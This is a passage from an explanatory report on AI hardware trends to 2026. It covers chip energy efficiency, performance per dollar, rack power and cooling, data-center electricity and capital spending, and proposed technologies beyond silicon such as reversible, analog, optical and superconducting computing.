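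Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, is only slightly more efficient than the B200's generation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds that Rubin's operations per joule are not strictly higher, because power per GPU rose from about 1 kilowatt to between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. Nvidia's figure of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per second for 72 GPUs implies 22 to 28 trillion low-precision operations per joule, compared with about 20 trillion for the B200, if Nvidia counts operations the same way for both.

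Efficiency at FP16 has roughly doubled since the H100. That is one of the 7.7 doublings in the 207-fold estimate, which leaves room for about another hundredfold gain. The doubling took four years, and the 40% annual trend would have given almost a fourfold gain in that time.

Chips have much more room to improve at FP4 than at FP16. The B200 does about 10 trillion FP4 operations per joule without skipping zeros, and the central estimate of the ceiling, 4.7 × 10^15, is 470 times higher. The FP4 and FP16 results differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that each halving of precision cuts energy use fourfold. On the B200, each halving cuts it only twofold, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* finds gains between twofold and fourfold across current chips. The energy needed to move numbers is roughly proportional to the number of bits, while the energy needed to issue instructions is roughly the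 same at any precision. If each halving still cut energy use only twofold at the ceiling, the FP16 limit would be four times higher, at about 820 times the H100's efficiency.

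## 2023 to 2026: more chips, more power and more heat

Nvidia's best chips became only about twice as efficient at FP16 between 2022 and 2026, but the largest AI data centers grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest single site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Companies achieved most of this growth by buying far more chips, and each new kind of chip drew more power than the one before.

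### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power buyers got per dollar in each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025. For 24 kinds of AI chip, it multiplied each one's peak speed by the number sold, added up the results and divided the total by the chips' total price in constant 2025 dollars. Popular chips therefore count for more than rare ones, whereas its earlier trends gave every model the same weight.

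Speed in this calculation means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's peak is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second at both FP16 and 8 bits. By this measure, a chip gains from lower precision only if its operations per second more than double when the number of bits halves.

By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, or doubled every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew only 6% a year, because most of the money went to H100s, whose price Epoch AI estimates fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for about four-fifths of the spending.

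In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed growth of 27% a year. Much of the difference comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI's series begins when the H100 was new and ends a year into Blackwell, so a single change of generation strongly affects the trend. Growth is slower over a longer period. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 of 2025 offers 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100 of 2020, which is about 30% a year. Epoch AI also priced the chips alone, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the prices of complete eight-GPU systems.

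Cheaper in-house chips did not drive the fast growth. Among Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 alone, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold over the period, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. Google and Amazon pay only manufacturing costs and their suppliers' margins for the chips they design, and on this basis Google's sixth-generation TPU offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. Nvidia's high margin may account for that entire gap.

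If performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year, it would rise about 2,900-fold in twenty years, compared with 120-fold at 27%. At the top of the confidence interval, it would rise about 25,000-fold, which is one-fortieth of a million-fold increase.

### Power per chip

| Chip | Year | Thermal design power (watts) | Peak FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | FP16 operations per joule (trillion) |
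|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 990 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000–1,200 | 2,500 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 4,000 | 1.7–2.2 |

FP16 speed rose 32-fold in nine years, which is five doublings. Power rose six- to eightfold, so higher power accounts for more than half of those doublings.

Engineers once considered 300 watts the upper limit for a high-end chip, Gwennap writes in *It's Getting Hot In Here*, an editorial for the research firm TechInsights. He explains that new manufacturing processes supply many more transistors but save little energy. Foundries advertise 20% to 30% less power per transistor with each new process, but in a typical processor the rising resistance of narrower wires cancels most or all of that saving. A designer who wants more speed therefore has to use the extra transistors,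 which leaves the customer to deal with the added heat.

Rubin's power rating is less certain than the others. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, an article in Tom's Hardware, says Nvidia raised it from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of AMD. At either figure, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at FP16.

Nvidia designed Rubin for lower precision. Its specifications list 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 4.4 times Rubin's FP16 speed, whereas the B200 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at FP16. Rubin is therefore 1.5 to 2.3 times as efficient as the B200 at 8 bits. A measure based on bit-operations will also overstate Rubin's performance, because the chip's score is 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at FP16.

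Gains on actual programs can be larger than any of these figures. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports tests of early Rubin samples by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. Running the language model DeepSeek R1, a Rubin system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system and five times as much per dollar. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as much per megawatt. Faster memory is probably one reason for the gain, since inference often has to wait for data. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.4 trillion on the H100. The SemiAnalysis result covers only one model, and training may not speed up as much.

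### Power per rack

Data centers keep their servers in racks, cabinets about two metres tall. Gwennap writes that many operators designed their buildings for about 15 kilowatts per rack, enough for dozens of ordinary servers but only one system with eight H100s. A rack full of those systems needs 70 kilowatts.

A Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts. The 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack draws 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs it, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned a rack called Kyber for late 2027 that would draw up to 600 kilowatts. Kyber may be delayed to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside the rack, according to SemiAnalysis, cited in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James,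 2026). Nvidia denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026).

Designers accept such concentrated heat because GPUs working on one model exchange data constantly, and copper links between them are fast and cheap only over short distances. Spreading the GPUs over ten racks would make them easier to cool but would slow communication between them.

Delivering the electricity is also harder. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 600-kilowatt rack would need 12,000 amperes at the roughly 50 volts common in racks, but only 750 at 800 volts. A wire's heat loss grows with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose about 250 times less power as heat at the higher voltage. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia described an 800-volt direct-current supply for its new racks at the Hot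 Chips conference.

### Air, liquid and in-chip cooling

Heat flows from a chip's transistors through the silicon into a piece of metal, and from there into a moving fluid that carries it away. It needs a temperature difference to do so:

temperature difference = power × thermal resistance.

A path with lower thermal resistance conducts heat better. If the silicon has to stay below 85 °C, an H100 cooled by air at 35 °C has 50 degrees available, so at 700 watts the path's resistance can be at most 0.07 degrees per watt. Under the same limit, a 2,300-watt Rubin cooled by water at 45 °C has 40 degrees available, so its path's resistance can be at most 0.017 degrees per watt, about a quarter as much.

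Air is convenient but carries little heat. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. To cool a 15-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 15 degrees, fans must move 0.8 cubic metres per second. At 120 kilowatts they must move 6.7 cubic metres per second, which is a wind of about 20 kilometres per hour through the whole front of the cabinet. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so moving eight times as much air through the same rack takes about 500 times the power.

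Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. A 230-kilowatt rack needs only about 5.5 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees. The water flows through channels in metal blocks called cold plates, which are pressed against the chips. The Rubin servers have no fans. Nvidia lets the water enter at up to 45 °C, which is hotter than the outside air in nearly any climate. Outdoor radiators can therefore usually cool the water without a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that uses a lot of electricity. But warmer water leaves a smaller temperature difference to draw heat out of the chip. Faster flow helps only up to a point, because the heat must still cross the silicon and the layers that join it to the plate.

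**In-chip cooling** shortens that path. Engineers can cut microscopic channels into the silicon and pump liquid through them, or spray fast jets of liquid at the chip's surface. TechSpot reports that researchers are studying both methods, along with immersing whole circuit boards in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. It notes that such upgrades can be expensive and disruptive in existing data centers.

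Interest in these methods is growing because newer chips release more heat per unit of area. An H100 releases about 90 watts per square centimetre if all its heat comes from a die of 800 square millimetres. If Rubin has two dies of that size, as the B200 does, it releases about 140. Both figures are a little high, because the memory beside the processor produces some of the heat.

Future processes will make this worse. James Myers and his colleagues at imec simulated chips made on the A10 process and on A5, two generations later. TechSpot reports that power density rose by 12% to 15%, and the chip ran about 9 degrees hotter at the same voltage. The increase in power density is small compared with the 40% per generation expected in theory at a fixed voltage and clock speed, partly because transistors hardly shrink between the two processes on imec's roadmap.

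Backside power delivery wastes less energy in the wires, so the chip can run at a lower voltage. But manufacturers have to thin the silicon to reach the transistors from below, and thinner silicon spreads heat less well. In imec's simulations, this raised local temperatures by as much as 14 degrees. Myers suggests dividing logic between layers, with one optimised for density and another for driving strong signals, which could lower the power density.

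Chips can also avoid overheating by slowing down when sensors detect too much heat, or by moving work from hot cores to cooler ones. These methods suit short bursts of heavy use, but AI training keeps nearly all the cores busy for weeks, so there are few cool cores to move work to.

Switches can physically be packed much closer together than cooling allows. A reader's comment on DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues that switches packed as tightly as possible would release 5 to 10 megawatts of heat per square centimetre, even if each used only the minimum energy. That is around a thousand times as much as the surface of the Sun releases over the same area.

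Designers can always spread the heat over more silicon and run the silicon more slowly, so cooling mostly makes computing more expensive and does not cap a data center's computing power.

### Supplying the electricity

Better cooling only slightly reduces the electricity a data center needs. Epoch AI assumes that large cloud companies' data centers use about 1.2 times as much power as their computers alone, because of cooling and electrical losses, and that other data centers use about 1.4 times as much. Even if cooling used no power and no electricity were lost, the same supply would therefore support only 20% to 40% more computing, and this gain could not be repeated.

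Operators can also use their power supply more fully. Thousands of GPUs training one model start and stop together, so their power use swings sharply, and the operator has to pay for enough capacity to cover the peaks. Nvidia says storing some energy in the rack lowers the peak by 13%, and all its power-management measures combined allow up to 40% more GPUs on a given supply.

Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts seems to depend on such measures. At 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts would power only 31,000 to 38,000 GPUs, even if none of it went to cooling.

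The rest has to come from new power plants and grid connections, or from on-site generators. The record expansion in proposals for sites above 100 megawatts continued in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence (2026), a research group that follows the data center industry. The largest proposed sites would generate their power entirely off the grid. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, partly because developers announced more gigawatt-sized sites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Some companies propose solar-powered data centers in orbit.

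### Growth of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at FP16 when they started.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed at FP16 | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
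| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Operations per joule | 1.34-fold |

Buying more chips and using better ones contributed about equally to the growth in speed. Energy efficiency grew far more slowly than speed, so operators used more power to make up the difference.

The growth rates depend on which systems are included. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s that drew 13 megawatts. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s, drew an estimated 300 megawatts and was about 57 times as fast. Speed grew only 1.9-fold a year between the two. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some early systems, including those of 2017 and 2018, were well above their trend line. Their data also cover only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity.

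Developers increased the computing used in their largest training runs even faster, by four- to fivefold a year, partly by making the runs 1.4 times as long each year. At that rate, the largest would last 16 months in 2030, which Pilz and colleagues think is probably too long to be worthwhile.

Growth has been faster since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues had projected that the leading system of June 2026 would equal 500,000 H100s and draw 600 megawatts. The actual record had already reached 760,000 in May. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the three largest sites in November 2026 at these levels of IT power:

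- Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic: 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2: 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene: 824 megawatts

With cooling, New Carlisle needs roughly 1.2 gigawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The 2025 projection did not reach 1.2 gigawatts until after June 2027. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

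Plans for 2028 point to slower growth. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, a doubling in about 16 months. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and builders can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years, so a larger site could still open by then.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they all ran at full power, including servers, networks and cooling. That is close to New York State's peak electricity demand. Worldwide AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months as of January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

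Memory supply has to grow too. A Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and an H100 carries 80, but the Rubin also uses more power, so the two have similar amounts per watt. If the power used for AI doubles, memory makers must supply about twice as much memory. A one-gigawatt site with 400,000 Rubin GPUs would hold about 115 million gigabytes.

Pilz and colleagues do not expect chip supply to stop an individual project before 2030. For that year, they project a system with two million chips, which would take between 1% and 27% of the world's annual output, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

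### Extending the trend to a million-fold

At 2.5-fold a year, a million-fold increase takes ln(10^6)/ln(2.5) = 15.1 years. Starting from Colossus in March 2025, it would arrive in 2040, well within twenty years. The other trends would by then have reached these levels:

1. **Power** would grow 2^15.1, or about 35,000-fold, from 300 megawatts to more than 10 terawatts.
2. **Hardware cost** would grow 1.9^15.1, or about 16,000-fold, from $7 billion to roughly $110 trillion. DSHR's Blog quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate of $209 trillion for the whole world's output in 2025.
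3. **The number of chips** would grow 1.6^15.1, or about 1,200-fold, to 240 million.
4. **Power per chip** would grow (2.0/1.6)^15.1, or about 29-fold, taking the H100's 700 watts to about 20 kilowatts.

This system would need about 10 terawatts of electricity, roughly three times the 3.5 terawatts the world now generates on average. Supplying that power would be harder than shedding the heat, because 10 terawatts is less than a hundredth of a percent of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight Earth absorbs.

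More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. The table shows how much power a system a million times as fast as Colossus would need under different assumptions about efficiency.

| Assumption about efficiency | Gain over Colossus | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by 2.5-fold speed and 2.0-fold power, for 15 years | 29-fold | 10 terawatts |
| Grows 1.34-fold a year for 15 years | 83-fold | 3.6 terawatts |
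| Reaches the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling | 207-fold | 1.4 terawatts |
| Grows 1.34-fold a year for 20 years | 350-fold | 0.9 terawatts |
| Reaches the top of Ho and colleagues' range | 1,000-fold | 0.3 terawatts |

Epoch AI (2025) equates 30 gigawatts with about 5% of the average US grid load, so that load is about 0.6 terawatts. Even in the last row, a single system would use half as much electricity as the whole United States. With present technology, total compute could grow a million-fold only if one project controlled a national power supply, or if chips approached the limits of silicon much sooner than the recent pace suggests.

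Some measurements show much slower growth in electricity use. In a paper summarised on DSHR's Blog, Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2024 at 1.5% and its recent growth at about 15% a year. At that rate, AI would use as much as everything else combined by about 2050. But 1.5% of world output is more than 50 gigawatts, well above the 30 gigawatts that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw. The share must therefore include ordinary data centers, whose slower growth hides much of the increase from AI.

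For a single system, the assumption that power can double every year is the one most likely to fail first. Pilz and colleagues also expect power to become the main constraint. They think a 2-gigawatt site is feasible in 2028, but that a 9-gigawatt site in 2030 would run into problems with permits, equipment and local opposition. Developers can get around this limit by training one model across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A company would then be limited by the combined capacity of its sites.

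For the industry as a whole, money is likely to run short first. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, chips included, doubling the 30 gigawatts of 2025 would cost about $870 billion in 2026. The next two doublings would cost about $1.7 trillion and $3.5 trillion respectively. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. That growth of 45% to 70% is less than a doubling, and not all of the money goes to AI. Epoch AI's figure may also be too low, since Quartz puts OpenAI's Stargate program at more than $400 billion for about 7 gigawatts, almost twice as much per gigawatt.

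Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that companies' capital spending was on trend to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. Companies can borrow for a while, but further growth then depends on lenders and investors, who need AI revenue to rise as well. If spending stopped growing, the computing power that companies add each year would rise only as fast as performance per dollar. At 27% to 49% a year, a million-fold increase would take 35 to 58 years.

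## To 2026: technologies proposed to go beyond present silicon chips

Ho and colleagues' estimated 207-fold ceiling for silicon applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, discard the energy used each time they switch, and keep memory separate from logic. A paradigm shift here means a technology that breaks one of these assumptions. The estimate already covers smaller transistors and better GPUs.

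The 2023 estimate also covers some new devices, such as tunnel transistors, in which electrons pass through the energy barrier instead of climbing over it. This filters out the hot electrons that cause the 60-millivolt limit, so the chip can run at a lower voltage. But the estimate already allows voltages down to 0.1 volts, so tunnel transistors would mainly help silicon approach its ceiling.

### Reversible computing

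The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer never has to erase its intermediate results:

1. It runs the program and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which turns the stored results back into blank memory.

Only the input and the answer remain. The price is about twice as many steps, plus enough memory to hold the history.

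Present chips waste far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. A typical logic signal on the industry's roadmap uses about 200 attojoules, some 70,000 times the limit. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from recovering the charge on the wires. Reversibility matters for this too, because a circuit can recover the charge with little loss only if it still holds the information about whether the wire is at 0 or 1.

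Engineers call the gentle method adiabatic switching. Its saving follows from the heat in a resistor:

1. Connecting a wire of capacitance C straight to a supply at voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, whatever the resistance R of the path.
2. If the supply instead rises steadily over a time T, the current is constant at I = CV/T.
3. The heat is then I²RT = CV² × RC/T.
4. Compared with step 1, the waste falls to 2RC/T. A rise that takes 20 times RC wastes a tenth as much.

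An ordinary gate switches in a small part of each clock tick and then waits, so designers can get some of this saving without slowing the clock. After that, a tenfold cut in energy means switching ten times more slowly. To do ten times as much work at the same power, a chip would therefore need 100 times as many transistors, because each would switch ten times more slowly. A hundredfold gain would take 10,000 times as many. Leakage also limits the gain, because a slower transistor leaks for longer during each operation.

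Running chips more slowly is also uneconomical at present prices. In 2023, an hour on an H100 cost $2.50, of which electricity was 10 cents. Doing the same work ten times more slowly would save 9 cents of electricity but add more than $20 in hardware costs. It makes sense only where chips are very cheap or a developer can't get more power.

Michael Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and now works for Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that swings up and down like a pendulum and recovers part of the charge. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in a test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41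 for an adder and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, at 500 MHz on a 22-nanometre process. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy divided by Ice River's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which agrees with the Science News figure.

That is roughly what one process generation saves at a fixed voltage. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised while it worked on the power supply, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance and area. Vaire had earlier said it could halve the electricity used by many computations, but no one had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it in Fortune. There is much less evidence for the company's longer-range claims. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that Vaire's road map includes a 4,000-fold gain in 10 or 15 years, and Vaire says on its website that all computation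 will be reversible in 15 years. By the rule above, slower switching alone would need 16 million times as many transistors to do 4,000 times as much work at the same power, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from better devices.

### Analog computing inside memory

AI chips spend much of their energy fetching numbers from memory. An analog memory array instead does arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Each cell stores one entry of a table as an electrical conductance G. A voltage V across the cell produces a current G × V, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire. An array with 256 rows does 256 multiplications and additions per column in one step, without switching the thousands of transistors that a digital circuit would use for each multiplication and addition.

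The weakness is precision. Suppose the result arrives as a voltage on a capacitor, and the reader must tell 2^b levels apart. Random heat makes the voltage fluctuate with a variance of k_BT/C. For this noise to be no larger than the rounding error of a b-bit number, the capacitor must hold enough charge that

CV² ≥ 12 × k_BT × 4^b.

At room temperature, the minimum energy for one analog reading is about 0.01 femtojoules at 4 bits, 3.3 at 8 bits and 830 at 12 bits. Each extra bit quadruples this energy, whereas going from 8 bits to 9 in a digital multiplier adds only about a quarter. Sharing one reading among 256 products makes the energy per product tolerable at 8 bits, though practical converters between analog and digital signals use far more than the minimum. Analog arrays therefore suit running trained models at low precision. Training is harder because it needs more precise numbers and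 constant rewriting, and many kinds of memory cell wear out or drift after writing.

One of the better measurements of analog computing came in 2023 from IBM's 14-nanometre test chip. It has 35 million phase-change cells, which store a value by how much of their material is crystalline, and it did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 GPU does about 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's digital test chip reached 95.6 trillion with 4-bit numbers on a newer process. Analog computing has therefore beaten commercial GPUs on energy efficiency, but it hasn't clearly beaten the best digital circuits. Capacity is also a problem, because a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion numbers, would fill 5,000 of IBM's chips at one cell per number.

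### Optical links and optical computing

Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, so the energy needed grows with distance. Light loses very little energy in a glass fibre, and an optical link uses nearly all its energy converting the signal at the two ends. Optics therefore saves energy over long distances. Ho and colleagues list about 0.6 picojoules to send a bit across a chip and 1 to 10 to send it to another chip. An optical link that used one picojoule per bit in total could save energy between chips but not within one.

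Fibre already connects racks, and Liu and Wong expect the next step to be optical connections in the same package as the GPU, so that hundreds of servers could work as one giant GPU with shared memory. Nvidia says that building the optics into its network switches cuts the power of a 1.6-terabit port from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to 6. The U.S. Department of Commerce has offered the chip maker GlobalFoundries up to $300 million to bring such packaging forward by two to three years, subject to a final review (*Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*).

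Of these technologies, optical links are closest to wide use, but they can save only the energy that links consume. If links took a fifth of a rack's power, replacing them with links that used none would make the rack 1.25 times as efficient. *Scaling Compute* (2026), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that an improvement in one component of new AI hardware may disappear, or become much more valuable, when measured across the whole rack.

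Optical computing goes further and does the arithmetic with light. A component that dims a beam to 40% of its brightness multiplies the beam's value by 0.4, and a detector that collects several beams adds them. The multiplication itself can take almost no energy. But light beams pass through one another without interacting, which makes it hard to build an optical switch, and there is no compact optical memory. The numbers have to be read from electronic memory, converted to light, and converted back. Photon counts also fluctuate randomly, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 65,000 photons, or 8 femtojoules, for each reading.

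Optical components are also at a disadvantage because they are much larger than transistors. The infrared light in these chips has a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres in air, some 30 times the gate pitch of TSMC's N5 process. An optical component 10 micrometres on a side, which is small for a device that modulates light, takes up enough room for almost 14,000 N5 transistors, or about three simple 16-bit multipliers.

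In 2025 the US company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion operations per second in a simplified 16-bit format, on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, 60% of the H100's figure. The processor is impressive as a working machine but has not yet shown an energy advantage.

### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. In superconducting logic, the switch is a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. The junction carries current without a voltage until the current passes a threshold, then emits a brief voltage pulse of fixed size, 2 × 10^-15 volt-seconds. Each switching event uses energy roughly equal to the threshold current times the pulse size. For a threshold of 0.1 milliamperes, that is 0.2 attojoules, about a thousandth of the roadmap's figure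 for a logic signal in silicon. Signals also travel between junctions without heating the wires.

These circuits usually run at about 4 kelvin, and a refrigerator has to pump their heat up to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least work this takes:

1. One joule of heat at 4 kelvin carries an entropy of 1/4 joule per kelvin.
2. The refrigerator must release at least that much entropy at 300 kelvin, which takes 300 × 1/4 = 75 joules of heat.
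3. One of the 75 joules came from the chip. The other 74 must come from the electricity supply.

Removing each watt of heat from a chip at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 watts, and large helium plants need about 250. With real cooling, a junction's 0.2 attojoules become about 50. That is a quarter of the energy the roadmap's silicon uses, but a logic gate needs several junctions, which removes most or all of that advantage. It is also about 140 times the 0.36 attojoules per switch and wire in the middle of the 2023 estimate. Cooling can't get round the Landauer limit either. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases a 75th as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator multiplies the total energy by 75.

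A large gain therefore requires superconducting circuits that are also adiabatic. In 2020 a group at Yokohama National University built a small processor from such circuits, with more than 20,000 junctions and a switching energy of 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction. Its designers estimated that, with cooling included, it used about 80 times less energy than comparable 7-nanometre silicon. This is the most encouraging measured result among the four candidates, but the processor handles only 4-bit numbers. The densest superconducting processes fit several million junctions on a square centimetre, while N5 fits over ten billion transistors. AI also needs a great deal of memory, and no dense, fast memory works at 4 kelvin.

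### Stacking chips

Unlike the candidates above, stacking silicon in layers keeps the same transistors and shortens the wires between them. Cutting a flat chip into four equal parts and stacking them leaves a footprint with a quarter of the area and half the width, so the longest wires become about half as long. Wires use perhaps half of a chip's energy, so halving the length of every wire would save a quarter. The real saving is smaller because short local wires hardly change. Links between separate chips gain more. According to a U.S. Department of Energy slide (2023), bonding chips face to face can make these links three times as energy-efficient and 15 times as dense.

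But the heat of all four layers has to leave through a quarter of the surface. Even if stacking saves the full quarter of the power, each square centimetre must shed three times as much heat as before. For a chip like the H100, that is about 270 watts instead of 90. The layers also heat one another. If the cooling plate sits on top, heat from the bottom layer crosses three boundaries between layers, heat from the next layer crosses two, and heat from the third crosses one. The temperature rise from top to bottom is therefore proportional to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, compared with 1 for a stack of two and 45 for a stack of ten.

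Memory is much easier to stack than logic because it releases less heat. Liu and Wong report test stacks with 12 layers of memory bonded onto a logic chip, 0.6 millimetres thick in total. They expect similar methods to link the parts of a trillion-transistor GPU, but they do not discuss how to cool it. Putting memory on top of a processor would reduce the energy needed to fetch data, which may matter more for AI than stacking logic on logic.

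### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Solar panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would have to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. That gigawatt ends up as heat, which has to leave as infrared radiation because there is no air or water to carry it away. A surface at 45 °C that radiates from both sides sheds at most about 1,000 watts per square metre, so the radiators would cover another square kilometre, and more if sunlight fell on them.

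A data centre in orbit thus needs no grid connection or cooling tower, but being in orbit doesn't reduce the energy each operation takes. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per FP16 operation wherever it is. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, which can show whether the chip survives launch and radiation but provides little evidence about cost at scale. If a machine a million times as fast as xAI's Colossus drew 10 terawatts, it would need nearly 30,000 square kilometres of solar panels, about the area of Belgium.

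Superconducting chips would be hard to cool in space too. The heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator at 4 kelvin would need an area of more than 30,000 square metres to shed one watt.

### Public programmes with a long-term target

The best-known programme with a two-decade target is the US Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2). *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2022) set the goal of raising the energy efficiency of semiconductors 1,000-fold over two decades, or doubling it every two years. A slide by the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) gives the original goal of January 2022 as a doubling every two years on top of the doubling every 2.5 to 3 years that smaller transistors still provided, for a combined gain of 100,000-fold or more in twenty years. The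 roadmap dropped this goal and aims for 1,000-fold in total. SLAC's *EES2 Pledge*, which members sign, sets the date at 2040, only 18 years after the launch, which would require a slightly faster pace.

A thousand-fold gain in efficiency over twenty years is close to what leading AI chips would reach anyway if their efficiency kept growing 40% a year, so the target amounts to continuing that trend. It lies at the top of the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible for silicon. In *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, the draft that the department published for comment, Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) set out 55 technologies and stated that none would reach the goal alone. For the near term they recommend simpler instructions of the kind GPUs use, and for the middle term tunnel transistors and other devices that switch at lower voltage. In their account,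 gains of 100-fold to 1,000-fold across the industry depend on devices from quantum and nature-inspired computing. They present the draft as neither a plan nor a forecast. They rate technologies by measures such as energy per bit or per switch, but a thousand-fold gain in one part of a computer can improve the whole very little.

EES2 membership grew from 21 organisations in 2022 to 65 by April 2024, according to Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap. V1.0 for Compute*. SLAC's *EES2 4th Anniversary & Pledge Signing* (2026), an announcement by the national laboratory that helps run the programme, scheduled the hundredth signature and the public release of the roadmap for 22 September 2026. Chip efficiency is behind schedule. It should have risen fourfold in four years, but from Nvidia's H100 to Rubin it roughly doubled at most at FP16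 and rose about threefold at 8 bits.

Britain's programme, run by ARIA, aims instead to cut the cost of AI hardware by more than 1,000 times. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* puts its funding at nearly £100 million. It funds a laboratory where start-ups can test new hardware in complete racks, and research projects that include the company Fractile's work on analog computing in memory, according to Data Phoenix. This target is harder than the American goal in one respect, because electricity is only a small part of the cost today, but it may be easier in another, because a chip sold without Nvidia's profit margin can be cheaper.

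### Is silicon enough?

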